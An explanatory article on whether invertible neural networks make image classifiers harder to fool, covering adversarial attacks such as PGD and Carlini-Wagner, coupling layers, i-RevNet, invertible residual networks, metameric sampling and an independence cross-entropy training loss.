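# Invertible neural networks as robust classifiers

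## What is an adversarial input, and what is an invertible network?

An invertible neural network is one whose input can be computed exactly from its output, up to rounding error. Ordinary image classifiers are not invertible because several of their layers map many different inputs to the same output. In the late 2010s, some researchers argued that classifiers with invertible layers might be harder to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Their argument combines research on attacks against classifiers with research on networks that lose no information.

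### Classifiers and their images

A classifier is a function that takes an input, here always an image, and returns one class from a fixed list. The image is a list of numbers, one per pixel for greyscale and three per pixel for colour. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, scale these numbers to lie between 0 and 1, and the examples below do the same. The network computes one score per class, called a logit, and the classifier returns the class with the largest logit. A function called softmax turns logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0.1 become roughly 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The classifier thus divides the space of all possible images into regions, one for each class. The decision boundary is the surface between regions, where the two highest logits are equal.

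Three collections of labelled images recur in the experiments.

| Dataset | Content | Image size | Numbers per image | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, grey | 28 × 28 | 784 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 10 |
| ImageNet | large colour photographs | usually 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 1,000 |

### Adversarial examples and their size

The best-known adversarial example is a picture of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled correctly, and raised or lowered its pixel values by 0.007. On GoogLeNet's own number scale, which does not run from 0 to 1, that is about one brightness step of an 8-bit image. GoogLeNet's output went from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to the survey *Adversarial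 Examples* (2018). A person cannot tell the two pictures apart. According to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), the change is smaller than one full step, 1/255 of the pixel range, so an ordinary 8-bit image file could not store it.

Goodfellow and colleagues traced the effect to many small changes adding up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n input numbers, with weights of average size m. An attacker who shifts every number by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the score by ε × m × n. With ε = 0.004, about 1/255 on the 0-to-1 scale, and m = 0.01, the score changes by about 0.03 for an MNIST digit and about 6 for an ImageNet photograph, a large change even though no single pixel changes visibly. Deep networks are not linear, but they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

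An adversarial input, in the broadest sense, is any input that an attacker designs to cause a wrong answer. This definition is hard to test because someone has to supply the right answer for every odd input an attacker might invent. Most work therefore uses a narrower definition, which *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) writes as two conditions. Given an image x that the classifier gets right, the changed image x* must receive a different answer, and the distance between x* and x must be at most ε. A change within this bound is called a small perturbation. The definition assumes that no change of that size alters what the image shows.

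Distance here means a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. If an attacker turns a three-pixel image with values (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) into (0.2, 0.8, 0.5), the change is (0, 0.3, −0.4). Its ℓ0 size is 2, the number of pixels that differ. Its ℓ2 size is its straight-line length, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. Its ℓ∞ size is 0.4, the largest change to any one pixel. An ℓ∞ bound of ε = 0.4 therefore permits this attack, while a bound of 0.3 rules it out.

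The bounds in common use are much tighter. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, uses 8/255 (about 0.031) in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*). The two CIFAR-10 bounds are far from equivalent. Shifting all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7, more than three times what the ℓ2 bound allows. None of these norms closely matches human judgement either. For example, Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, an ℓ2 change of 19, and showed the result beside the original photograph with random noise of exactly the same ℓ2 size.

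A threat model states what the attacker may do, including the norm and bound on the perturbation and the attacker's access to the network. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses "white-box" for an attacker who has the network's architecture, its weights and the details of any defence. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the output, which may be the scores or only the winning class. Researchers mostly hold defences to the white-box standard because an attacker without that access can train a substitute network, attack it, and use the resulting images on the real target, where they often work too.

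### How three attacks search

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the workhorse. The attacker starts at a random point within distance ε of the original image and computes the gradient of the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction that raises the loss. In the ℓ∞ version every pixel then moves a fixed step α in its own direction, and the attacker clips back whatever has strayed outside the bound:

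x_next = clip( x + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x) )

The attacker repeats this for tens or thousands of steps. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better.

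The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the network assign it to a class the attacker has chosen. It minimises the size of the change plus a constant c times the gap between the highest logit among the other classes and the logit of the chosen class. Once the chosen class has the highest logit, the second term is zero, leaving only the size of the change to minimise. If c is too small, the attack changes the image too little to succeed, and if c is too large, it succeeds with a bigger change than necessary. A binary search finds a value in between.

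The boundary attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), uses only the classifier's final answer, not its gradients. It starts with an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as pure noise, and moves it towards the original. At each step it draws a random sideways move, adds a small move towards the original, and keeps the result only if the classifier is still wrong. The image ends up moving along the decision boundary until it can get no closer to the original. This takes a large number of queries. On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, the median squared change per pixel was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

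### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under a stated attack and bound. If an attacker perturbs 1,000 images and the classifier labels 460 of them correctly, its robust accuracy is 46%. Mądry and colleagues reported that figure for their CIFAR-10 network against white-box PGD. The same classifier scored 64% when the attacker had to use a substitute network to craft the attack. A better attack can only lower the number, so a published robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one, which is sometimes much lower.

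When a weak classifier looks robust, the usual cause is gradient masking, which hides useful gradients from an attacker. PGD relies on those gradients, so it fails on such a network even though adversarial examples lie close by. Defensive distillation, an early defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then fooled it on every image they tried. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference, found that seven relied on masked gradients, and defeated six of those completely and one in part. They also listed warning signs, such as a black-box attack beating a white-box one, a single large step beating many small ones, or random guessing finding adversarial examples that PGD missed. An attack with no limit on how much it changes the image should always succeed,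 because it can replace the whole image, so any failure means the attack isn't working properly.

A fair test therefore requires an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence it targets. Such attacks are easy to do badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing tools to circumvent thirteen published defences, nearly all of which their own inventors had tested with adaptive attacks. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen. One of the defences was a generative classifier, which models the inputs of each class and picks the class under which the input is most likely. Some invertible classifiers are of this type, so their robustness figures need the same scrutiny.

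### Invertible functions

A function is invertible when each output comes from exactly one input. For example, the function that sends the pair (a, b) to (a + b, b) is invertible because subtracting the second output from the first recovers a, so (7, 2) must have come from (5, 2). Two of the most common operations in image classifiers are not invertible. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so −3 and −1 both become 0 and the original number can't be recovered. Max-pooling keeps only the largest number in each small block of pixels. It reduces the block (0.1, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2) to 0.7, losing the other three values and the position of the largest.

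A ReLU layer can lose the information needed to tell one digit from another. In *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018) took a small MNIST network with 100 ReLU units in its first layer. They constructed images of a "6" and a "4" that produce exactly the same first-layer output as an image of a "3", so no later layer can tell the three images apart.

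Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built an ImageNet classifier out of invertible layers. This disproved the belief, held by many researchers, that some loss of information was necessary and that deep networks succeed because they discard irrelevant detail. The classifier still has to lose information, since it turns some 150,000 numbers into one of 1,000 answers, but it does so only at the final readout, where it converts its internal code into class scores.

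### Stretching and information

An invertible network's output can change a lot or a little when its input changes slightly. The Jacobian describes the effect of small changes near a given input. It is the table of rates at which each output number changes with each input number. For the function that sends (a, b) to (3a, 0.1b), the Jacobian has 3 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so a shift of 0.01 in a changes the first output by 0.03, and the same shift in b changes the second by 0.001. The singular values of the Jacobian are its stretching factors along perpendicular directions, here 3 and 0.1. For the inverse function, they are the reciprocals, 1/3 and 10.

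The Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between any two inputs. In this example it is 3, so inputs 0.5 apart have outputs at most 1.5 apart. A huge Lipschitz constant can make a classifier vulnerable to adversarial examples, because tiny changes to the input may cause large changes in the logits. But *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) proves that adversarial examples also arise in systems whose Jacobians are not large. Vulnerability also depends largely on how close an image lies to the decision boundary. If the top two logits are 1.00 and 0.99, lowering the first by 0.006 and raising the second by the same amount swaps their order.

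Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, usually in bits. If an image is equally likely to belong to any of four classes, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about its class. A feature that narrows the choice to two classes carries 1 bit of mutual information with the class, and a feature that identifies the class carries 2. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) uses the identity I(y; x) = I(y; F(x)) for an invertible network F, an input x and its class y. This means that the network's internal code, F(x), carries exactly as much information about the class as the image does. An ordinary network's code can carry the same amount or less. The identity applies to the whole code, but a readout may use only a small part of it.

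### Two claims about robustness

The case for invertible networks as robust classifiers rests on two separate claims. The first comes from Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, who argue that ordinary training yields classifiers that rely on a few highly predictive features and ignore others that matter just as much to a person. They call this failing excessive invariance. An invertible network keeps the ignored features in its code, so a suitable training objective should help the classifier use everything relevant to the class.

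The second claim is that an invertible network can help detect an attack. Certain invertible networks can assign every image a probability density, which measures how typical the image is of the training set. A classifier with such a model could compare an input with what each class normally looks like and refuse to answer when the input fits none of them. On this view, an adversarial example might still cross the decision boundary, but the model would assign it a low density, so the classifier could reject it.

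## How does an invertible network carry its whole input through every layer?

A classifier has to transform its input in complicated ways, but most complicated functions have no inverse. Invertible networks therefore use such functions only where they don't need to be inverted, most commonly in a coupling layer, which changes one half of its input by an amount computed from the other half.

### Coupling layers

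Call the two halves u and v. An additive coupling layer passes u through unchanged and adds some function t of u to v:

forward: u′ = u, v′ = v + t(u)

inverse: u = u′, v = v′ − t(u′)

The layer can be inverted because it outputs u unchanged, so we can compute t(u) again from the output and subtract it. Suppose t(u) = u². The pair (3, 1) becomes (3, 1 + 9) = (3, 10). To invert this, we square the first number, 3, to get 9, and subtract that from the second, which gives 10 − 9 = 1. Squaring has no inverse, since 9 could come from 3 or from −3, but the calculation never has to recover 3 from 9.

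In a real network, u and v each contain thousands of numbers, and t is a small neural network. It can include ReLUs, convolutions or anything else, provided its output is the same size as v. Inverting the layer takes about as much computation as running it forwards, because both directions compute t once. Jacobsen and colleagues compare the design to Feistel ciphers, encryption schemes that can also be reversed without inverting their scrambling function.

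Dinh and colleagues introduced the coupling layer to deep learning in 2014 with a network called NICE. Researchers later used NICE's descendants to sharpen low-resolution images, hide one image inside another and generate adversarial examples, according to *AMIF* (2026), a paper on combining medical images. *Galaxy Morphology Classification with Counterfactual Explanation* (2025) uses an invertible network to sort galaxies by shape.

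An affine coupling layer multiplies as well as adds:

forward: u′ = u, v′ = s(u) · v + t(u)

inverse: u = u′, v = (v′ − t(u′)) / s(u′)

If an affine layer has s(3) = 2 and t(3) = 9, it turns the pair (3, 1) into (3, 11), and (11 − 9)/2 recovers the 1. The scale s must never be zero, because the inverse divides by it. In *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020) compute s as exp(α · tanh(·)), which is always positive and stays between e^−α and e^α. Unlike additive layers, which preserve volume, affine layers can expand or compress regions of the input space, which helps the network model probability densities.

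Either kind of layer leaves u unchanged, so if every layer modified v, u would reach the end of the network as raw pixels. Two such additive layers in a row would amount to a single layer that adds t₁(u) + t₂(u) to v. The halves therefore have to swap roles. If a second layer adds twice the second number to the first, it turns (3, 10) into (23, 10). Undoing the second layer (23 − 20 = 3) and then the first (10 − 9 = 1) recovers the input, (3, 1). After two layers, each half of the output depends on both halves of the input.

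Swapping the halves is the simplest way to mix them, but Mackowiak and colleagues instead multiply the channels by a fixed random orthogonal matrix after each coupling block. Such a matrix only rotates or reflects, so it always has an inverse. They found no practical benefit in learning the mixing matrix, and an unconstrained learned matrix can become non-invertible during training and crash the run.

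### Shrinking the image without dropping pixels

An image classifier usually reduces the height and width of its internal grid so that later layers can combine information from larger parts of the picture. Max-pooling does this by discarding values, while invertible downsampling rearranges them and keeps them all. It divides the grid into 2 × 2 blocks and stacks the four values of each block as four channels at a single position. (A channel is one sheet of numbers covering the whole grid, such as the red values of a photograph.) The block (0.1, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2), which max-pooling reduces to 0.7, becomes one position holding all four numbers. A 4 × 4 grey image becomes a 2 × 2 grid with four channels and still has 16 numbers.

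Five such steps take an ImageNet photograph from 224 × 224 positions with 3 channels to 7 × 7 positions with 3,072 channels. Both contain 150,528 numbers. Because an invertible network can neither add numbers nor drop them, it is narrow in its early layers, where ordinary networks are already wide. At the 56 × 56 stage, the invertible network of Mackowiak and colleagues has 48 channels, while ResNet-50 has 256. By the last stage, the invertible network has 3,072 and ResNet-50 has 2,048.

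### The i-RevNet

Jacobsen and colleagues assembled these parts into the i-RevNet in 2018. Its predecessor, the RevNet of Gomez and colleagues (2017), already used coupling layers, but kept max-pooling and other lossy downsampling between them. The i-RevNet replaces those steps with invertible downsampling. Writing a and b for the two halves, an ordinary block computes

new a = b, new b = a + F(b)

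so the swap is part of the block. The inverse is b = new a, followed by a = new b − F(b). F consists of three convolutions, with batch normalisation and a ReLU before each. The ReLUs inside F do lose information, but the block keeps its own copy of b, so the loss does no harm.

The i-RevNet has two versions. The bijective one has 100 blocks, or 300 layers, and holds 150,528 numbers at every depth, so images and codes correspond one to one. The injective one has 56 layers and starts by appending channels of zeros, which doubles the count to about 301,000. Different images still get different codes, but many possible codes match no image. In return, the early layers are wider. Jacobsen and colleagues ran the bijective network forwards and then backwards on the ImageNet validation images and recovered them with an average relative error of 3 × 10⁻⁶, close to the rounding error of the computer's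 arithmetic.

In the bijective version, the readout that follows the last block loses information in three steps:

1. Spatial averaging replaces the 49 values of each channel with their mean, which reduces 150,528 numbers to 3,072. Shuffling the 49 values within a channel, for instance, makes no difference to the mean.
2. A ReLU sets every negative mean to zero.
3. A linear projection turns the 3,072 remaining numbers into 1,000 logits, each a weighted sum.

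The averaging alone leaves 147,456 independent directions in which the code can change without affecting any logit, even though the invertible layers preserve all the information along those directions.

### Invertible residual networks

Coupling layers need to split their input, and the choice of split affects how well the network performs. Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2019), in *Invertible Residual Networks*, avoided the split by starting from the residual network, or ResNet, whose blocks add a correction g(x) to their input x. They proved that such a block is invertible whenever the Lipschitz constant of g is below 1. Two different inputs a distance d apart then receive corrections that differ by less than d, so their outputs cannot be the same. The guarantee fails at a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. For example, if g(x) = −x, the block outputs 0 for every input. The condition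 is sufficient but not necessary, since a coupling layer is invertible however steep its function t is.

The inverse has no formula, but a simple procedure called fixed-point iteration can compute it. If y = x + g(x), then x = y − g(x). The procedure starts with the guess x = y, puts it into the right-hand side, and uses the result as the next guess. For example, in the block x + 0.5 sin x, the term 0.5 sin x has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5 because its slope is never steeper than 0.5. The input 1 produces y = 1 + 0.5 sin 1 ≈ 1.4207, from which the iteration recovers 1.

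| Step | Guess for x | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4207 | 0.4207 |
| 1 | 0.9264 | −0.0736 |
| 2 | 1.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 3 | 0.9944 | −0.0056 |
| 4 | 1.0015 | 0.0015 |
| 5 | 0.9996 | −0.0004 |

A Lipschitz constant of 0.5 guarantees that each step at least halves the error. Here the error shrinks faster, because the slope of 0.5 sin x near x = 1 is only about 0.27.

In the image classifiers, g contains three convolutions with simple nonlinear functions between them. Those functions never stretch distances, so g meets the condition if no convolution stretches them either. During training, Behrmann and colleagues estimate the largest stretching factor of each convolution and scale its weights down whenever the estimate exceeds a chosen limit c below 1. The estimate can be slightly low, so they also measured the factors of the trained networks exactly and found them all below 1. The constraint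 increased the time for a forward and backward pass on 128 images from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds. Inversion took 5 to 20 iterations per block to produce reconstructions that looked perfect, or 0.15 to 0.75 seconds for 100 CIFAR-10 images.

Ordinary ResNets are not guaranteed to be invertible. On CIFAR-10, fixed-point iteration failed completely to recover images from a ResNet trained without the constraint, and roughly two-thirds of the layers in such networks had stretching factors well above 1. On MNIST, unconstrained ResNets were invertible, which surprised the researchers.

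### Neural differential equations

A third design treats the network as a continuous flow. A residual block moves its input a short distance, like one step in a simulation of a drifting particle. A neural ordinary differential equation, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces these steps with continuous motion. A network computes a velocity at every point, the input follows these velocities for a fixed time, and its final position is the output. Two paths never cross, so running the flow backwards in time recovers the input.

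Because its paths cannot cross, the flow cannot compute some functions. On a number line, no such flow can send 1 to −1 and leave 0 where it is, because the moving point would have to pass through the stationary one. Appending coordinates filled with zeros, as the injective i-RevNet does, gives the paths room to go round each other. Numerical errors can also build up when a solver runs the equation backwards, and practitioners seldom use these models for standard tasks, according to *Momentum Residual Neural Networks* (Sander, Ablin and colleagues, 2021).

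### What invertibility costs in accuracy

Jacobsen and colleagues compared both i-RevNets with two similar networks on ImageNet. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the class with the highest logit is wrong.

| Network | Invertible up to the readout | Top-1 error | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | no | 24.7% | 26 million |
| RevNet | no | 25.2% | 28 million |
| i-RevNet, injective | yes | 24.7% | 181 million |
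| i-RevNet, bijective | yes | 26.7% | 29 million |

An invertible network could match ResNet-50's accuracy, but only with about seven times as many parameters. At a similar size, its error rate was 2 percentage points higher. Jacobsen and colleagues attributed this gap to the narrow early layers and expected more tuning to reduce it. The i-RevNets also took about a third longer to train than plain RevNets.

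The i-RevNet disproved a strong reading of the information bottleneck principle. The principle holds that the best internal representation keeps whatever predicts the class and discards as much as possible of everything else. If a network had to do this to generalise to new images, the i-RevNet should have failed on ImageNet, but its training loss fell almost exactly as ResNet-50's did.

Jacobsen and colleagues then looked at what the network does instead of discarding information. Using 100 of the ImageNet classes, they trained two simple classifiers on the spatially averaged features at each depth. Both classifiers became steadily more accurate with depth, in both the i-RevNet and a ResNet. At the final layer, they kept only the directions along which the features varied most, and accuracy dropped noticeably only when about 200 or fewer remained. So the network gathers the information relevant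 to the class into a small subspace and keeps the irrelevant variation elsewhere in the representation.

The invertible residual network's loss of accuracy depends on the limit c. Behrmann and colleagues measured the classification errors below, including on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The unconstrained network has the same architecture but no limit on stretching.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
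|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.38% | 6.69% | 23.97% |
| c = 0.9 | 0.40% | 6.78% | 24.58% |
| c = 0.8 | 0.42% | 6.86% | 24.99% |
| c = 0.7 | 0.40% | 6.93% | 25.99% |
| c = 0.6 | 0.42% | 7.72% | 27.30% |
| c = 0.5 | 0.86% | 8.71% | 29.45% |

With the limit c set to 0.9, guaranteeing invertibility lowers CIFAR-10 accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. Tightening the limit to 0.5 lowers accuracy by two points on CIFAR-10 and more than five on CIFAR-100. A standard ResNet-164 of similar depth and width had an error of 5.50% on CIFAR-10, so part of the gap to ordinary networks comes from other features of the architecture. These networks also start by padding the image with zeros, and leaving out the padding lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by about 2 points.

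How much accuracy a network loses by being invertible depends heavily on its architecture and on what the comparison holds fixed. Behrmann and colleagues trained an i-RevNet, which is a coupling network, on CIFAR-10 with settings comparable to ResNet-164's and got an error of 5.6%, about the same as ResNet-164's. *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification* (Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues, 2020) compared a coupling network with a ResNet that had the same number of parameters and the same training procedure, and reported errors of 9.22% for the coupling network and 6.51% for the ResNet. When Behrmann and colleagues retrained Glow, a coupling network designed to generate images, purely as a classifier, its error was above 12%, while an invertible residual network of matching depth and width reached 8.03%.

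### More recent classifiers

In 2020, Mackowiak and colleagues brought the accuracy of a fully invertible ImageNet classifier closer to that of ResNet-50. Their network replaces spatial averaging with a discrete cosine transform, which computes each channel's mean and 48 other numbers that preserve the rest of its content. It then picks the class whose learned centre is nearest to the resulting code. The most accurate version classified 76.27% of images correctly, compared with 77.40% for ResNet-50, when both combined predictions over ten crops of each image. It had 77.5 million parameters, compared with 25.6 million for ResNet-50, and needed about twice the computation.

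Most later work on reversible classifiers has aimed instead to save memory. Training requires every layer's output, which an ordinary network has to store but a reversible network can recompute from the next layer's output. A few lossy layers do no harm for this purpose, so the most accurate designs are only partly invertible. Sander and colleagues gave ResNet blocks a velocity that carries over from one block to the next, which makes the blocks invertible. Their 101-layer version had an ImageNet error of about 23%, compared with 22% for the ordinary ResNet-101.

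Mangalam, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Reversible Vision Transformers*, made a reversible version of the vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and combines information across them. Each block is a coupling layer whose functions are the transformer's two standard components. A first attempt reached only 12.1% accuracy on ImageNet. After they removed the shortcut connections inside the blocks and adjusted the training, the base model reached 81.8%. This matched the accuracy of its ordinary counterpart, with the same 87 million parameters and about an eighth of the memory per image. However, the layer that first encodes the patches is an ordinary one. In the small model, it reduces each patch from 768 numbers to 384, so the network loses information before the first reversible block.

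*Reversible Column Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) reports the highest accuracy. Its largest model classified 90.0% of ImageNet images correctly after additional training on a larger private dataset. The design passes features through a series of subnetworks, called columns, with reversible connections between them. Only these connections are lossless, so the downsampling inside each column can still discard information.

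## Why might keeping all the information make a classifier harder to fool?

The attacker who made a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon changed the picture only slightly. Jacobsen and colleagues looked for the opposite failure, where the picture changes almost completely but the classifier's answer stays the same. They found such pictures for nearly any image they tried, and traced both failures to classifiers relying on a few highly predictive features.

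### Errors of sensitivity and errors of invariance

Write D(x) for the classifier's answer to an image x, and O(x) for the true class, as a careful person would judge it. An attacker turns x into x*. There are two ways for the attack to succeed:

perturbation-based: O(x*) = O(x), but D(x*) ≠ D(x)

invariance-based: O(x*) ≠ O(x), but D(x*) = D(x)

A perturbation-based adversarial example exploits a classifier's sensitivity to changes it should ignore. The small perturbations in the usual threat models are a special case, where the adversarial input x* lies within a distance ε of the original input x. An invariance-based adversarial example exploits excessive invariance, which means the classifier fails to respond to changes that alter the true class.

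Behrmann's doctoral thesis, *Principles of Neural Network Architecture Design* (2019), which gives the fuller proofs, distinguishes three degrees of invariance. Two images may produce the same values at some inner layer, the same logits, or only the same final answer. Images that match at one layer also match at every later one, so the "3", "4" and "6" that share a first-layer output in a small ReLU network are an extreme case. The image pairs from Jacobsen and colleagues have the same logits, so they share every class probability as well as the winning class.

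If the attacker may change the image by any amount, the definitions of perturbation-based and invariance-based adversarial examples cover the same images. A picture of a whale that the classifier labels "goldfish" is perturbation-based if the attacker started from a correctly classified whale, and invariance-based if the attacker started from a goldfish. The algorithm in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searches in both directions on ResNet-50. To study invariance, it changes the network's internal representation of an image as much as possible while holding one unit's activation steady. To make adversarial examples, it changes that activation as much as possible while changing the image as little as possible.

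When the attacker is restricted, the two searches can find different faults. Behrmann shows this with two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The classifier must identify which sphere a point lies on, and it does so by computing the point's distance from the centre with 10 of the 500 coordinates left out. It is almost always right on random test points, because those 10 coordinates typically contribute only 2% of the squared distance.

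An attacker who starts on the inner sphere can leave the 490 visible coordinates alone and enlarge the 10 hidden ones until the point reaches the outer sphere. This changes the true class without changing the classifier's answer, and for a typical point it takes a move of about 0.70. An attacker who starts on the outer sphere can shrink the visible coordinates and enlarge the hidden ones to keep the point on that sphere, while the classifier's answer switches to "inner". Neither attack works from the other sphere, so a researcher who ran only one of them would miss the classifier's weakness on the other sphere.

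Reducing a classifier's excessive invariance need not reduce its excessive sensitivity, or vice versa. For a linear classifier, Behrmann relates sensitivity to the largest singular value of its matrix, and invariance to the smallest one and to the directions that the matrix sends to zero. These can vary independently. For example, the score 100a for an input (a, b) is very sensitive to a and does not depend on b. Adding b to the score would remove the invariance to b without changing the sensitivity to a. On MNIST, training against small perturbations can even make excessive invariance worse.

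### The fully invertible RevNet

An ordinary classifier's invariances are hard to list, because each ReLU layer adds its own and they differ across the input space. The i-RevNet confines them to its readout, which still combines averaging, a ReLU and a linear projection. Jacobsen and colleagues replaced this with the simplest readout possible. In their fully invertible RevNet, the output has as many coordinates as the image, and the first few, one per class, are the logits. The largest logit determines the predicted class, and the remaining coordinates, the nuisance variables, are not used for classification.

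On ImageNet, the classifier uses only 1,000 of the code's 150,528 coordinates. The other 149,528, more than 99%, are nuisance variables. Its top-1 error was 29.5%, almost 3 percentage points higher than the bijective i-RevNet's. The design is less accurate, but it makes the classifier's invariance explicit, because two images receive the same logits exactly when their codes differ only in the nuisance variables.

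### Metameric sampling

In colour science, metamers are lights that differ physically but look the same to a person. Jacobsen and colleagues borrowed the word for images that differ to a person but look the same to the classifier. Metameric sampling makes them from two images, A and B, of different classes:

1. Run A through the network and keep its logits.
2. Run B through the network and keep its nuisance variables.
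3. Join the two into a single code.
4. Run the network backwards on that code to get a new image.

Suppose a coupling layer maps (a, b) to (a, b + a²), where the first output is the logit and the second is the nuisance variable. Input A = (3, 1) then has the code (3, 10), and input B = (1, 5) has the code (1, 6). Combining A's logit with B's nuisance variable gives the code (3, 6), which the inverse maps to (3, 6 − 9) = (3, −3). This new input has exactly the same logit as A. The attack requires no search or gradients, so gradient masking cannot stop it.

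The new image shows where the network stores information about the class. If the logits held everything that a person uses to recognise A, the new image should still show A's class, perhaps in the style of B. If it shows B's class, the nuisance variables hold information that a person uses but the classifier does not. The new image may also be meaningless noise, since the network may never have processed that combination of logits and nuisance variables. Behrmann therefore counts a metamer as an adversarial example only if it would look natural to an observer.

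Jacobsen and colleagues first tried the method on points from two spheres with the same centre. They plotted the classifier's answers on a plane through a data point and its metamer, and found a path on this plane from one sphere to the other along which the answer never changed. They also trained a second classifier on the nuisance variables alone, and it did not have this fault, so the nuisance variables contained information about the radius that the original classifier had not used.

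On MNIST and ImageNet, the metamers looked like B. The ImageNet ones were close to natural photographs, yet the network gave each of them exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as A. Virtually any image could be altered to show the content of any class without changing its logits.

Non-invertible networks can fail in the same way. ResNet-152, a standard ImageNet classifier, has no inverse, so Jacobsen and colleagues attacked it with gradients. They adjusted the pixels of one image to minimise the squared difference between its logits and those of another. The result was again an image with one class's content and another class's logits. When a network is invertible, an attacker can produce such images exactly and with little computation.

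A metamer that lies within ε of B is also a small-perturbation adversarial example for B, since it looks like B but the classifier gives it A's answer. Its code differs from B's only in the logits, so its distance from B depends on how strongly the inverse network stretches a change in the logits, which metameric sampling does not control.

### Why ordinary training leaves class information unused

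The standard training loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.99 gives 0.01. Lowering this loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the class y and the logits. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute excessive invariance to what the loss leaves out.

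An invertible network's code carries exactly as much information about the class as the image x does. The chain rule of mutual information splits that total in two ways:

I(y; x) = I(y; logits) + I(y; nuisance | logits)

I(y; x) = I(y; nuisance) + I(y; logits | nuisance)

The term I(y; nuisance | logits), where the vertical bar means "given", is the information about the class y that the nuisance variables add when the logits are already known. Once the logits identify the class of every training image, this term is zero and minimizing cross-entropy can't add any more class information to the logits. But the nuisance variables may still contain a lot of information about the class on their own.

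Suppose a classifier is trained on equal numbers of bananas and tomatoes. Every banana is yellow and long, and every tomato is red and round. Colour and shape each carry 1 bit about the class, but together they still carry only 1 bit because they are redundant. If the logits encode colour and the nuisance variables encode shape, both lines of the chain rule become 1 = 1 + 0. Cross-entropy can therefore reach its minimum while the nuisance variables, which the classifier doesn't use to predict the class, still hold a full bit about it. An attacker can then make the classifier classify a round tomato as a banana by painting it yellow.

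The second line of the chain rule suggests a remedy. If training reduces I(y; nuisance) to zero, I(y; logits | nuisance) must rise to 1 bit, because invertibility fixes the total. An ordinary network could also bring I(y; nuisance) to zero by deleting the shape of the fruit, which would leave the classifier as easy to fool as before.

### The independence cross-entropy loss

To apply this remedy, Jacobsen and colleagues added a second network, the nuisance classifier, which tries to predict the class from the nuisance variables alone. For each training image the loss is

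−log p(correct class, from the logits) + log q(correct class, from the nuisance variables)

where p is the main classifier's probability and q is the nuisance classifier's. The invertible network trains to make this sum small, and the nuisance classifier trains to make it large. The nuisance classifier thus searches for class information in the nuisance variables, and the invertible network rearranges its code so that there is none to find.

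The second term corresponds to a lower bound on the information in the nuisance variables:

I(y; nuisance) ≥ H(y) + average of log q(correct class)

H(y) is the uncertainty about the class before anyone sees the image. For ten equally likely digits it is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. If the nuisance classifier always gives the correct digit a probability of 0.5, the average logarithm is −1, so the nuisance variables carry at least 2.32 bits of information about the digit. If that probability is only 0.1, the bound falls to zero. The true amount may be larger, because a weak nuisance classifier can miss information. Behrmann lists this as an open problem and suggests looking for an upper bound to minimise instead.

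Jacobsen and colleagues also added a likelihood term to the training objective. It fits a separate bell curve to each nuisance variable and is higher when the training images fall where those curves are high. A correction for how much the network expands or compresses volume stops the network from raising the likelihood just by squeezing all its outputs together. Behrmann proves that this term, together with cross-entropy, pushes the logits and the nuisance variables towards independence. The term also makes training more stable.

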